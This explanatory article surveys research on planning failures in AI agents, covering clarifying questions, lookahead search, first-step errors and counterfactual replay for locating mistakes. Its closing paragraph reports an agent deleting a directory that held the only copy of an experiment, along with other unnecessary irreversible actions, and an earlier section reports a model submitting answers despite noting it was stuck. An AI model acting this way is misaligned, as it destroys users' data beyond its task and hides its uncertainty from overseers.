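Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made them by changing solvable tasks slightly, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to arrive. The instructions explained how to declare a task impossible, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. When the models planned in advance, more than half of their correct declarations were for a single task, in which the robot had no way of picking up a ball. The acting agents usually carried on until they tried something impossible.

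In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, the models made the opposite mistake of declaring a task impossible only once. They could therefore have given up much more readily without abandoning many solvable tasks.

The early reasoning model o1-preview was better at this, but it still recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in an earlier test cited by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. To test a current agent, a developer can take tasks it completes reliably and remove something each one needs, such as a file or a permission. The test should mix these with unchanged tasks, because otherwise an agent that always gives up would get a perfect score.

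### Early guesses in a conversation

Users often reveal what they want a little at a time, so a model may fill the gaps with guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this by cutting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

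A model given every detail except the melting might answer three hours, which assumes that no snowballs melt. Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and ran each conversation ten times. Average performance was 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. The models could answer at any turn, and a correct answer ended the conversation, so they often had several chances to get it right.

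When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. When the pieces arrived gradually over a conversation, the models' best runs were only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to propose full answers too soon, make assumptions about the missing details and then rely too heavily on their earlier answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same trouble.

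A further experiment suggests that the earlier answers are part of the cause. GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the gradual conversations and 76.6% when the simulated user repeated all the facts in one last message. It scored 90.9% when it received the same facts as a list in a fresh conversation, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replied in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the simulated users were unrealistically passive. When the model guessed wrong, these users supplied the next fact without correcting it, which the model could take as agreement. A real user would often object. Liu and colleagues also consider early guesses reasonable, because training rewards models for giving a helpful provisional answer. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets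 it.

A separate model call, the mediator, turned the conversation into a single complete request before another call answered it. The mediator followed rules learned from a few earlier failures. The table shows average scores on four of the original six kinds of task.

| Model | Whole instruction | Gradual conversation | Gradual conversation with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
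| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The criticism of the simulated users is fair, and the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to real conversations. But the mediator's success does not show that the original explanation was wrong. The simulated user had supplied all the facts by the end, so the model no longer lacked information. The mediator's rules told it to collect details only from the user and ignore the model's replies, so rewriting the request also removed the model's early guesses. Removing them should help if the models were relying on them too much.

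*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also reports a drop in all five models tested, though the size of the drop varied by model and task. The models that did best with complete instructions did not always have the smallest drops.

In a plan-and-execute agent, an early plan can play the same role as an early answer. If the user adds a requirement after the planner has started, writing a new plan from the user's messages alone is probably safer than patching the old one.

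### Removing one detail from a complete request

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with missing information on longer tasks. They started with complete requests to use software tools, do work in a simulated company or repair code, and removed one or two details from each. A removed detail could be about the goal, a constraint such as a budget, an input such as which file to use, or the context, such as which team "the team" means. They then ran agents on the altered requests to see whether each missing detail mattered. This gave 285 tasks, some of which the agents could still complete by working out what was missing.

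The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the version where agents could ask questions, a simulated user had the missing details.

| Tasks and model | Complete request | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Tools, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
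| Code, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The option to ask helped agents a lot when they used it, but some models hardly ever asked on the code tasks. The size of the losses depends partly on the choice of tasks. Pu and colleagues picked original tasks that the models could already do, and on half of the tool tasks, agents had always failed without the missing detail. Losses may be smaller on everyday requests.

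Vague wording could do more harm than omitting a detail. In trials with Gemini 3 Flash, agents given a phrase such as "the file" often chose a file confidently, whereas a missing detail was sometimes easier to notice. A developer who runs this test should therefore try deleting a detail and then try replacing it with something vague.

Writing a plan may help an agent notice what it doesn't know. In a comparison of four agent designs using GPT-5.2, the plan-and-execute design asked questions most often, in 80% of runs. It did slightly better than the simplest design on tasks where the missing detail was essential, but the simplest design had the highest success rate overall.

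### How long an answer remains useful

Even a good question can come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 84 of Pu and colleagues' tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points during the run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They measured these points as a share of the number of actions an agent typically took when given the complete request. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

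| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but most of that benefit was gone by 30%. A wrong goal affects nearly every later action, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find the input itself.

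Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs remain useful until about halfway through. The evidence for this on the tool tasks is weak, because 36% is barely above the 33% without an answer, and the 36% comes from 28 combinations of model and task. They also write that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but on the code tasks even the latest answers about goals and inputs were better than none. It generally makes sense to settle the goal first, but a late answer can still help.

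When the agents could choose for themselves, they tended to ask late. Each model did 100 runs on the simulated company tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Asking too little and too much

An agent cannot ask early about a gap it has not yet found. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, many of which appeared only once the agent began to explore. Some were missing values, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated person who knew the answers.

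In a test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. This seriously limits planners that ask all their questions before anyone has looked at the data. A plan-and-execute agent needs a way for the executor to report gaps, and the agent needs another chance to ask questions after the first few steps.

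Trinh and colleagues score both kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. The combined score, Ask-F1, is:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If it asks 50 questions to do so and only four are relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

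| Tasks and model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Code, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

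Success fell steeply partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Recall is a better measure of how much the agents missed.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and continued from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad or poorly targeted questions about the databases. An assumption audit may help an agent that overlooks gaps, but an agent that detects them and continues anyway needs a rule that makes it stop.

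Training can improve this judgment. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-32B for relevant questions and penalised it slightly for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on code tasks, and vice versa.

### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

A question interrupts somebody, so it should save more than it costs. Let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong, R the cost of redoing the work if it is, and c the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when:

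p × R > c

Suppose an agent is about to build a quarterly report and assumes the user means calendar quarters. There is a 20% chance that the user means the company's financial quarters, and redoing the report would take 30 minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes. If a question would take up 2 minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask. If it is equally unsure about the colour of a heading, which would take a minute to change, the expected loss is 12 seconds and the agent should choose one without asking.

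Under this formula, the same question is also worth less later in a run. If the agent has already spent 25 minutes on the wrong report, an answer can save only the last 5 minutes. With the same 20% chance of being wrong, the expected saving is 1 minute, which is less than the time lost by asking. This assumes that somebody will find the mistake later and have the report redone. If nobody would notice it, or if the next action is a payment that the agent can't reverse, R is much larger and even a small doubt can justify a question.

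The calculation assumes that the agent asks the right question and gets a useful answer. If only a quarter of its questions uncover the problem, the expected saving at the start falls from 6 minutes to 1.5, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The hardest number to estimate is p, because an agent that doesn't notice an assumption in effect treats p as zero. Listing the assumptions first at least makes the agent consider each one.

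Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may find the answer in the tests or in the record of past issues. It also notes that an agent can ask, carry on with other parts of the task, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents depend on the same person, one agent's question can delay the others, so c should include that delay.

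Agents ask fewer questions when the prompt says the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy. Over 300 runs, the model asked 266 questions with the waiting user and 124 with the busy one. Asking raised a measure of partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the agent gained more per question when the user was busy but completed less of the work.

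Asking more questions would not solve most of the problems that remain in newer models. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds put 74 web tasks into their own words. The nine models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 69% of the requirements when given the original requests and 44% when given the users' versions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not raise its score on the users' versions, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

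Only 17% of the cases where the users' wording lowered the score were due solely to something the user had left out. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned but still got at least one requirement wrong. Another 11% were not real failures, because the agent had stopped when the user wanted it to. An audit should therefore also take each requirement the user stated and find the step in the plan that meets it.

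## Spotting choices made before their consequences are checked

In the lighthouse example, the information available to the planner did not show that the story also calls the building "the tower". But a planner can also fail when it has every fact it needs, by choosing the step that looks best at that moment without checking its consequences. Asking the user more questions or reading more documents will not prevent this kind of early commitment, because no information is missing.

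### When the best-looking step is a dead end

In an invented example, a traveller has to reach an island today and has no time to turn back. The planner has the complete train, bus and ferry timetables. It scores each possible first step between 0 and 1, based on how close the step brings the traveller to the island.

| First step | Score | Possible second step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train to East Harbour | 0.9 | None, because no ferry leaves from there | Stranded |
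| Train to North Pier | 0.8 | None, because no ferry leaves from there | Stranded |
| Bus to the ferry terminal | 0.4 | Ferry to the island | Arrives |

A planner that makes a greedy choice, taking the step with the highest score, sends the traveller to East Harbour. The train runs as expected, so the preconditions of the first action hold and nothing seems wrong until the traveller looks for a ferry. The planner had the ferry timetable but chose before using it. Without the timetable, the fault would have been an unsupported assumption.

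Lookahead means simulating what follows from an action before choosing it. A planner that looked one step beyond each option would find that both trains lead to dead ends and choose the bus.

A planner can keep several candidates without looking ahead. Beam search, a common method, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial plans and drops the rest. If it kept two, it would keep both trains and drop the bus before checking any ferries. If it kept three, the bus would stay, but adding a third harbour with a score of 0.7 and no ferry would push the bus out again.

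### Traps in a graph with nothing hidden

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, looked for this fault in question answering over knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts where links such as "born in" connect people, places and things. The agent starts from something named in the question and follows one link at a time to look for the answer. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer, and the agent could see the available links at every step, so missing information could not explain a failure.

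The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, for most of this diagnosis, and changed only how the agent chose its next link. They also identified traps, which were possible first steps that had one of the highest scores but led to a place from which the answer was unreachable or much further away, even though another first step did lead to the answer.

| Way of choosing | Took a trap first | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
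|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search, eight candidates | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE, a more thorough lookahead | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than greedy choice. Wang and colleagues think adding up scores reinforces whatever made the trap attractive. The recovery rates are harder to compare because the methods made different errors on different questions.

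The researchers then forced the agent's first step. All the methods did about equally well after a correct step, and all of them failed after a trap. The failures follow partly from the definition of a trap, which can be a step that leaves no route to the answer. But a greedy agent that started correctly did as well as one that looked ahead, so most of the difference between the methods came from the first step.

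### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about these methods. They write û(s, a) for the score of action a in state s. Greedy choice means picking the action with the highest û(s, a). The return R is a plan's total reward.

1. **Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad.** Suppose û(s, a) > û(s, b) for two actions in some state. Then for any number M > 0 and any task of at least two steps, there is an environment in which greedy choice gets R = 0 and the best plan gets at least M. The proof has the same structure as the island example: a leads nowhere, and b leads to a reward of M one step later.
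2. **A wider beam does not remove the problem.** Beam search ranks partial plans by their total score so far, û(s₀, a₀) + … + û(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). For any beam width B, there is an environment in which it drops the only best plan after the first step and gets 0 instead of M. The proof gives B + 1 useless first steps a score of 1 and the right one a score of 0.
3. **One step of lookahead can be enough.** In some environments, every method that relies only on û gets 0, while a planner that simulates one step beyond each candidate action gets the highest possible return.

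Lookahead can fail in the same way if the reward lies further ahead than the simulation goes. For a task of H steps and a lookahead of k steps, there are environments in which the planner falls short of the best return by at least:

R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 13-step task, a three-step lookahead can therefore miss three such rewards and a five-step lookahead two. (In this formula k includes the candidate action itself, so the lookahead in the third proposition would have k = 2.)

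All these results describe worst cases. The proofs construct an environment in which the score is misleading, but they don't show how often real tasks are like that. If the score correctly predicted the final outcome of each action, greedy choice would be optimal. The argument therefore depends on whether a language model's judgement of a step accounts for what comes later.

### How FLARE looks ahead

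Wang and colleagues built FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) to make the agent consider consequences explicitly. Before each action, it does the following:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The software runs 16 simulations, each up to three actions long.
3. A language model compares the simulated sequences and scores each one as a whole.
4. The software passes each score back to every action in the sequence, so the value of a first action becomes the average score of the sequences that started with it.
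5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value and then plans again from the new state.

In the island example, every sequence that starts with a train would end at a harbour without a ferry and get a low score. The sequence with the ferry would get a high score, and the bus would get the credit.

The simulations have to try promising actions without neglecting the others. At each state, the software therefore picks the action with the highest value of:

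Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q(s, a) is the action's average score so far, N(s) is the number of times the simulations have visited the state, N(s, a) is the number of times they have tried the action there, and c is 1.4. Suppose the simulations have visited a state ten times, trying one action eight times with an average score of 0.6 and another twice with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 1.31 for the first action and 1.73 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second.

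Across two agent designs and four models (two sizes of Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), FLARE raised average accuracy on the hardest of three question sets from 59.8% with greedy choice to 71.8%. On the other two sets, average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 89.9% and from 76.5% to 87.8%. Plain two-step lookahead achieved roughly half of each gain. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth.

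On the household tasks in ALFWorld, FLARE raised the success rate of a ReAct agent using GPT-4o-mini from 61.3% to 77.8%. A similar search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, so looking ahead seems to have contributed more than replanning after every action. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, wrote out its thoughts and reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Training may therefore achieve much of what FLARE does.

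Lookahead takes a lot of compute. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average with Llama 3.1 8B, and about 61,000 for similar accuracy when the researchers removed the limit on candidate actions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a simple one-step lookahead in which one model call proposes K actions, K calls predict their results and one call chooses between them. With five candidates, that makes seven calls per step, compared with one for ReAct.

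On the graph questions, FLARE's remaining failures were more often loops or stopping too soon than bad early choices. Outside a graph, the simulations may be wrong, because a model has to predict what a website or a person will do. The agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) could consult a simulator, but they hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its predictions. It therefore makes sense to save lookahead for steps that are hard to undo and whose results the agent can predict fairly well.

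### Whether reasoning models choose greedily

Wang and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as greedily choosing the step with the best local score. That fits the agents they built, but a reasoning model can compare several routes in its chain of thought before it acts. None of the four models in their main comparison was a reasoning model.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, show that written reasoning can contain a real search. They gave models graphs with several equally long branches leading out from a centre, and asked for the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the first points look alike, so scoring them locally can't identify the right one. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better than chance only up to a depth of seven steps. Models that learned to trace the route in writing solved graphs with twenty steps, the most the researchers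 tried, after 20 rounds of training updates. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models have also written valid plans of more than 200 steps, which would be surprising if the models always took whichever step looked best next.

But a model can write down a search and make little use of it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row, a board game similar to noughts and crosses, on a grid of four rows and nine columns. They analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, which excluded GPT-5 and Claude. They turned the moves and replies that each model considered into a tree, then tried to predict its choice in two ways. The first method passed the values of the deepest positions back up the tree, much as FLARE does. The second used only the position immediately after each candidate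 move. The second method predicted choices better for every model they could fit. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the first alone was right on 512.

The researchers then deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

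This doesn't prove that the lookahead was useless. A paragraph about the move itself may contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring distant positions is sensible if the model can't predict them reliably. More searching did go with more wins, mainly because the stronger models considered more candidate moves rather than looking further ahead. These results come from a single game, but they are a good reason not to treat a paragraph of lookahead in a model's reasoning as evidence that it checked its choice.

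*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes a related weakness in reasoning models. The models tested made invalid steps and explored the same options repeatedly, and their performance fell sharply as problems became more complex. A reasoning model can therefore do more than choose greedily, but its search can be too unsystematic to find a dead end in time.

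### Checking an action and knowing where it leads

A planner for the island trip has to determine whether a train leaves for East Harbour and where the traveller will be afterwards. It also has to determine whether any sequence of steps leads from East Harbour to the island. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that answering these two kinds of question draws on separate abilities.

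The study used ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning tasks in 13 PDDL domains. Some questions are about which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others are about which facts can never become true, which actions can never become possible, or what every valid plan has to achieve along the way. The 11 models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had at most 27 billion parameters.

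The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a statistical model with two abilities better than one with a single ability. The probability of a correct answer was:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its matching difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly, and perfecting the first ability would raise that only to 20%.

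Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as checking single actions and the second as working out what is reachable. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly any better at the second, with estimated effects of model size (on a logarithmic scale) of 4.34 and 0.07. Chain of thought raised the first by 1.81 and slightly lowered the second. A planner with this profile would choose steps that it can take but that don't lead to the goal, as the very small model trained by Belcamino and colleagues did in unfamiliar domains.

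To find out what the models lacked, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true in each task. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the list's content must have helped. A partial list lowered accuracy to 36.9%, and a false list lowered it by a similar amount.

When the model wrote its own program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the task wrongly or missed possibilities. When the list was right, the model always answered correctly. For tasks with a formal description, it is therefore safer to have conventional planning software work out what is reachable, and to give the planner the result only if it is complete.

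With the list, accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 10.0% on questions about actions that can never become possible, and it fell slightly on questions about what every plan has to achieve, so the missing list can't fully explain the weaker ability. The form of the question also makes a large difference. With chain of thought, the models averaged about 3% when they had to name an impossible action and 63% when they only had to answer yes or no, although guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Tests of planners should therefore require them to produce an answer, not just confirm one.

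The study included no frontier models, but *PetriBench* (2026) offers some evidence about them. It tests models with questions about how the state of a system can change. On one set, Claude Opus 5 scored 94.5% on easy questions and 60.0% on hard ones. More reasoning effort did not help there either, with scores of 94.0% and 54.5%.

### False first steps

A first step might also be bad because of the way language models start a response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a model has an overall plan for its response, but that the plan shifts as the model writes. They describe this with Bayes' rule, in slightly simplified form:

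P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here I is the prompt and s is a possible response. P(s) reflects what the model usually writes for that kind of task, and P(I | s) reflects how well the response fits this particular prompt. A prompt written by a person differs from text the model would produce. According to Yan and colleagues, this makes the model's estimate of which responses fit uncertain, so P(s) dominates at first. As the model generates more text, the uncertainty falls and the response follows the prompt more closely. If they are right, P(s) has the most influence on the first step of a plan, where a mistake can do the most harm.

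Researchers tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with lists of numbers. In one experiment, the models guessed the heights of random adults. As the list grew, the models' internal activity became a better predictor of the numbers they would write a little later. That fits the idea, but a model that had settled into a repetitive pattern could produce the same result.

In the other experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the random list and 9.4 after a list of 64 numbers it had written itself. But the improvement was clear for only three of the seven averages tested, and for two others the model's own list made the first number less accurate. For Qwen, the source of the list made no statistically significant difference. The theory is therefore still tentative, and continuing a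 list of numbers is very different from planning actions.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that for models trained on the reasoning of other models, whether the reasoning started with "Let" or "To" could greatly change its length, structure and accuracy. The choice of strategy also varied with irrelevant words in the question, so a surface cue may sometimes cause the false first step.

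### Forcing a different first step

A developer can test whether the first step caused a failure by changing that step and nothing else:

1. Restore the situation before the first step, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.
2. Have the planner list the other first steps it could take, and pick one.
3. Make the agent take that step, then let the same planner and executor continue without help. Repeat this about ten times.
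4. Do the same with the original first step.
5. Compare the success rates.

The fourth step, rerunning the agent with its original action, is easy to skip, but it is needed because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls these reruns a placebo and measures every change against them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise runs the agent forward several times, because each rerun also changes the chance events in all the later steps.

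If the agent succeeds in two of ten runs with the original first step and eight of ten with the alternative, the original step was probably a bad choice. The developer then has to check whether the planner's context already showed that the step led to a dead end. If it did, the planner committed too early and lookahead should help. If not, the plan rested on an unsupported assumption. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten runs with the original step, the failure was probably due to chance. If nearly all runs fail with either step, the developer should try another alternative before looking for the fault later in the run.

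The forced step should not reveal the rest of the solution. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models the start of a solution to competition mathematics problems. The start contained the reasoning for the correct answer, but in one version the researchers had changed the answer by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% of the problems right after the correct start and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B got 71.4% and 37.0%. The models often failed to recover from the altered start, but it contained nearly the whole solution, so an ordinary first step would probably have less influence. For the island trip, a fair test would force the agent to take the bus without mentioning the ferry.

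## Finding the first mistake in a run and measuring how it spreads

Changing an agent's first step shows whether that step was at fault, but the mistake that ruins a run can come at any point. A long run often contains many mistakes, some of them caused by earlier ones. Correcting these later mistakes does not fix the one that caused them.

### Labelling a run step by step

To find the first mistake, a developer can work through the record of a failed run:

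1. Divide the run into steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. Judge only the reasoning and the action, because the result comes from the environment.
2. Read from the beginning and label each step right or wrong on what the agent knew at that point. Covering up the later steps helps to keep hindsight out of the labels.
3. Mark the earliest wrong step as the first mistake.
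4. For each later wrong step, ask whether it would have been right if the earlier steps had been right. If so, it is an inherited error. If not, it is a root error.
5. Replace the first mistake with a correct step and rerun the agent from there, to confirm that the mistake mattered.

Answering specific questions first makes fault labels more consistent. In *AgentRx* (2026), a language model answers several such questions before it names a fault, including whether the agent already had all the information it needed at that step.

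In the lighthouse example, running the search is sensible. The first mistake is in the plan, which treats whatever the search returns as a full list of Mara's visits. The list that includes her brother's visits is harder to label, because the label depends on what the executor was given. If it was given only the instruction to list the visits, it followed it correctly and the error is inherited. If it was also given the question, it should have left out the brother's visits, so the list is a new mistake.

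Studies also differ in which step they look for. Suppose an agent has to update a customer's address. At step 2 it edits the wrong customer's record, at step 4 it notices and undoes the change, and at step 7 it saves the right customer's address with the wrong postcode. The first mistake is at step 2, but the task fails because of step 7. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which here is step 7. *Aegis* (2025) also leaves out errors that the agent corrects before they affect the outcome.

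The definition of "first mistake" can change which error is identified, because agents repair many of their errors. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. They set aside the one critical error in each run and followed the other 331. The agents later repaired 62% of these, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but affected nothing.

### Confirming a mistake by replacing it

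Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They call for a rerun in which only the suspected cause changes.

*ReplayRCA* reruns the agent five times with a new action and five times with the original one, and turns the difference into a score called causal repair:

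causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Thirteen recent models each read 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and proposed one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. The differences were too small to rank the models reliably.

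One run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Three other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and its successes rose from none to between one and three out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the agent's successes fell from three out of five to none.

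Several steps could therefore repair this run, and a benchmark that accepted only one would mark the others wrong. If the 13 models had been scored on naming the step that most of the others chose, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth.

If replacing a step fixes the run, that step wasn't necessarily the first mistake, because a good action late in a run can make up for an earlier error. If the replacement doesn't fix the run, the original step may still have been wrong, because another mistake can remain. In the lighthouse example, adding "tower" to the search and changing nothing else would bring in Mara's other visit, but the agent would answer 4. Keeping only Mara's visits, without widening the search, would give 1. The agent needs both corrections to answer 2.

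The restored state also has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every case matched. So before testing a replacement, it is worth restoring a state and continuing without any change to check whether the original run repeats itself.

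### What happened in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled mistakes in 2,518 runs for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The runs included 1,851 computer-use tasks in a Linux terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The software and terminal agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are well behind current ones. Some of the science agents used newer models, including GPT-5.5.

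A step counted as an error if the agent committed to something in it, it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led the task away from a solution. Reading a file, for example, did not count as a commitment. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on its position with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

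The table sorts the runs by outcome and by whether the annotators could find a first mistake.

| | First mistake found | No first mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | 808 |
| Failed | 779 | 588 |

After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning, and in 72.6% it kept going without correcting the mistake. All three happened in only 13.7% of runs. When an agent noticed a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. Agents caught a mistake without such help in only about one run in seven.

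These figures leave out the 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, in which the annotators found no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues think these runs failed gradually, through several weak decisions. Some of the agents may instead have left out something necessary without taking a clearly wrong step, or the annotators may have missed a mistake.

The end of a failed run rarely shows that something went wrong. The last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, a figure that includes the runs in which every step looked correct.

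A run can also pass its test and still do harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still passed its test. A separate safety check found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and three quarters irreversible. The annotators had labelled 54% of these actions as correct steps, so evaluators have to check for harm separately.

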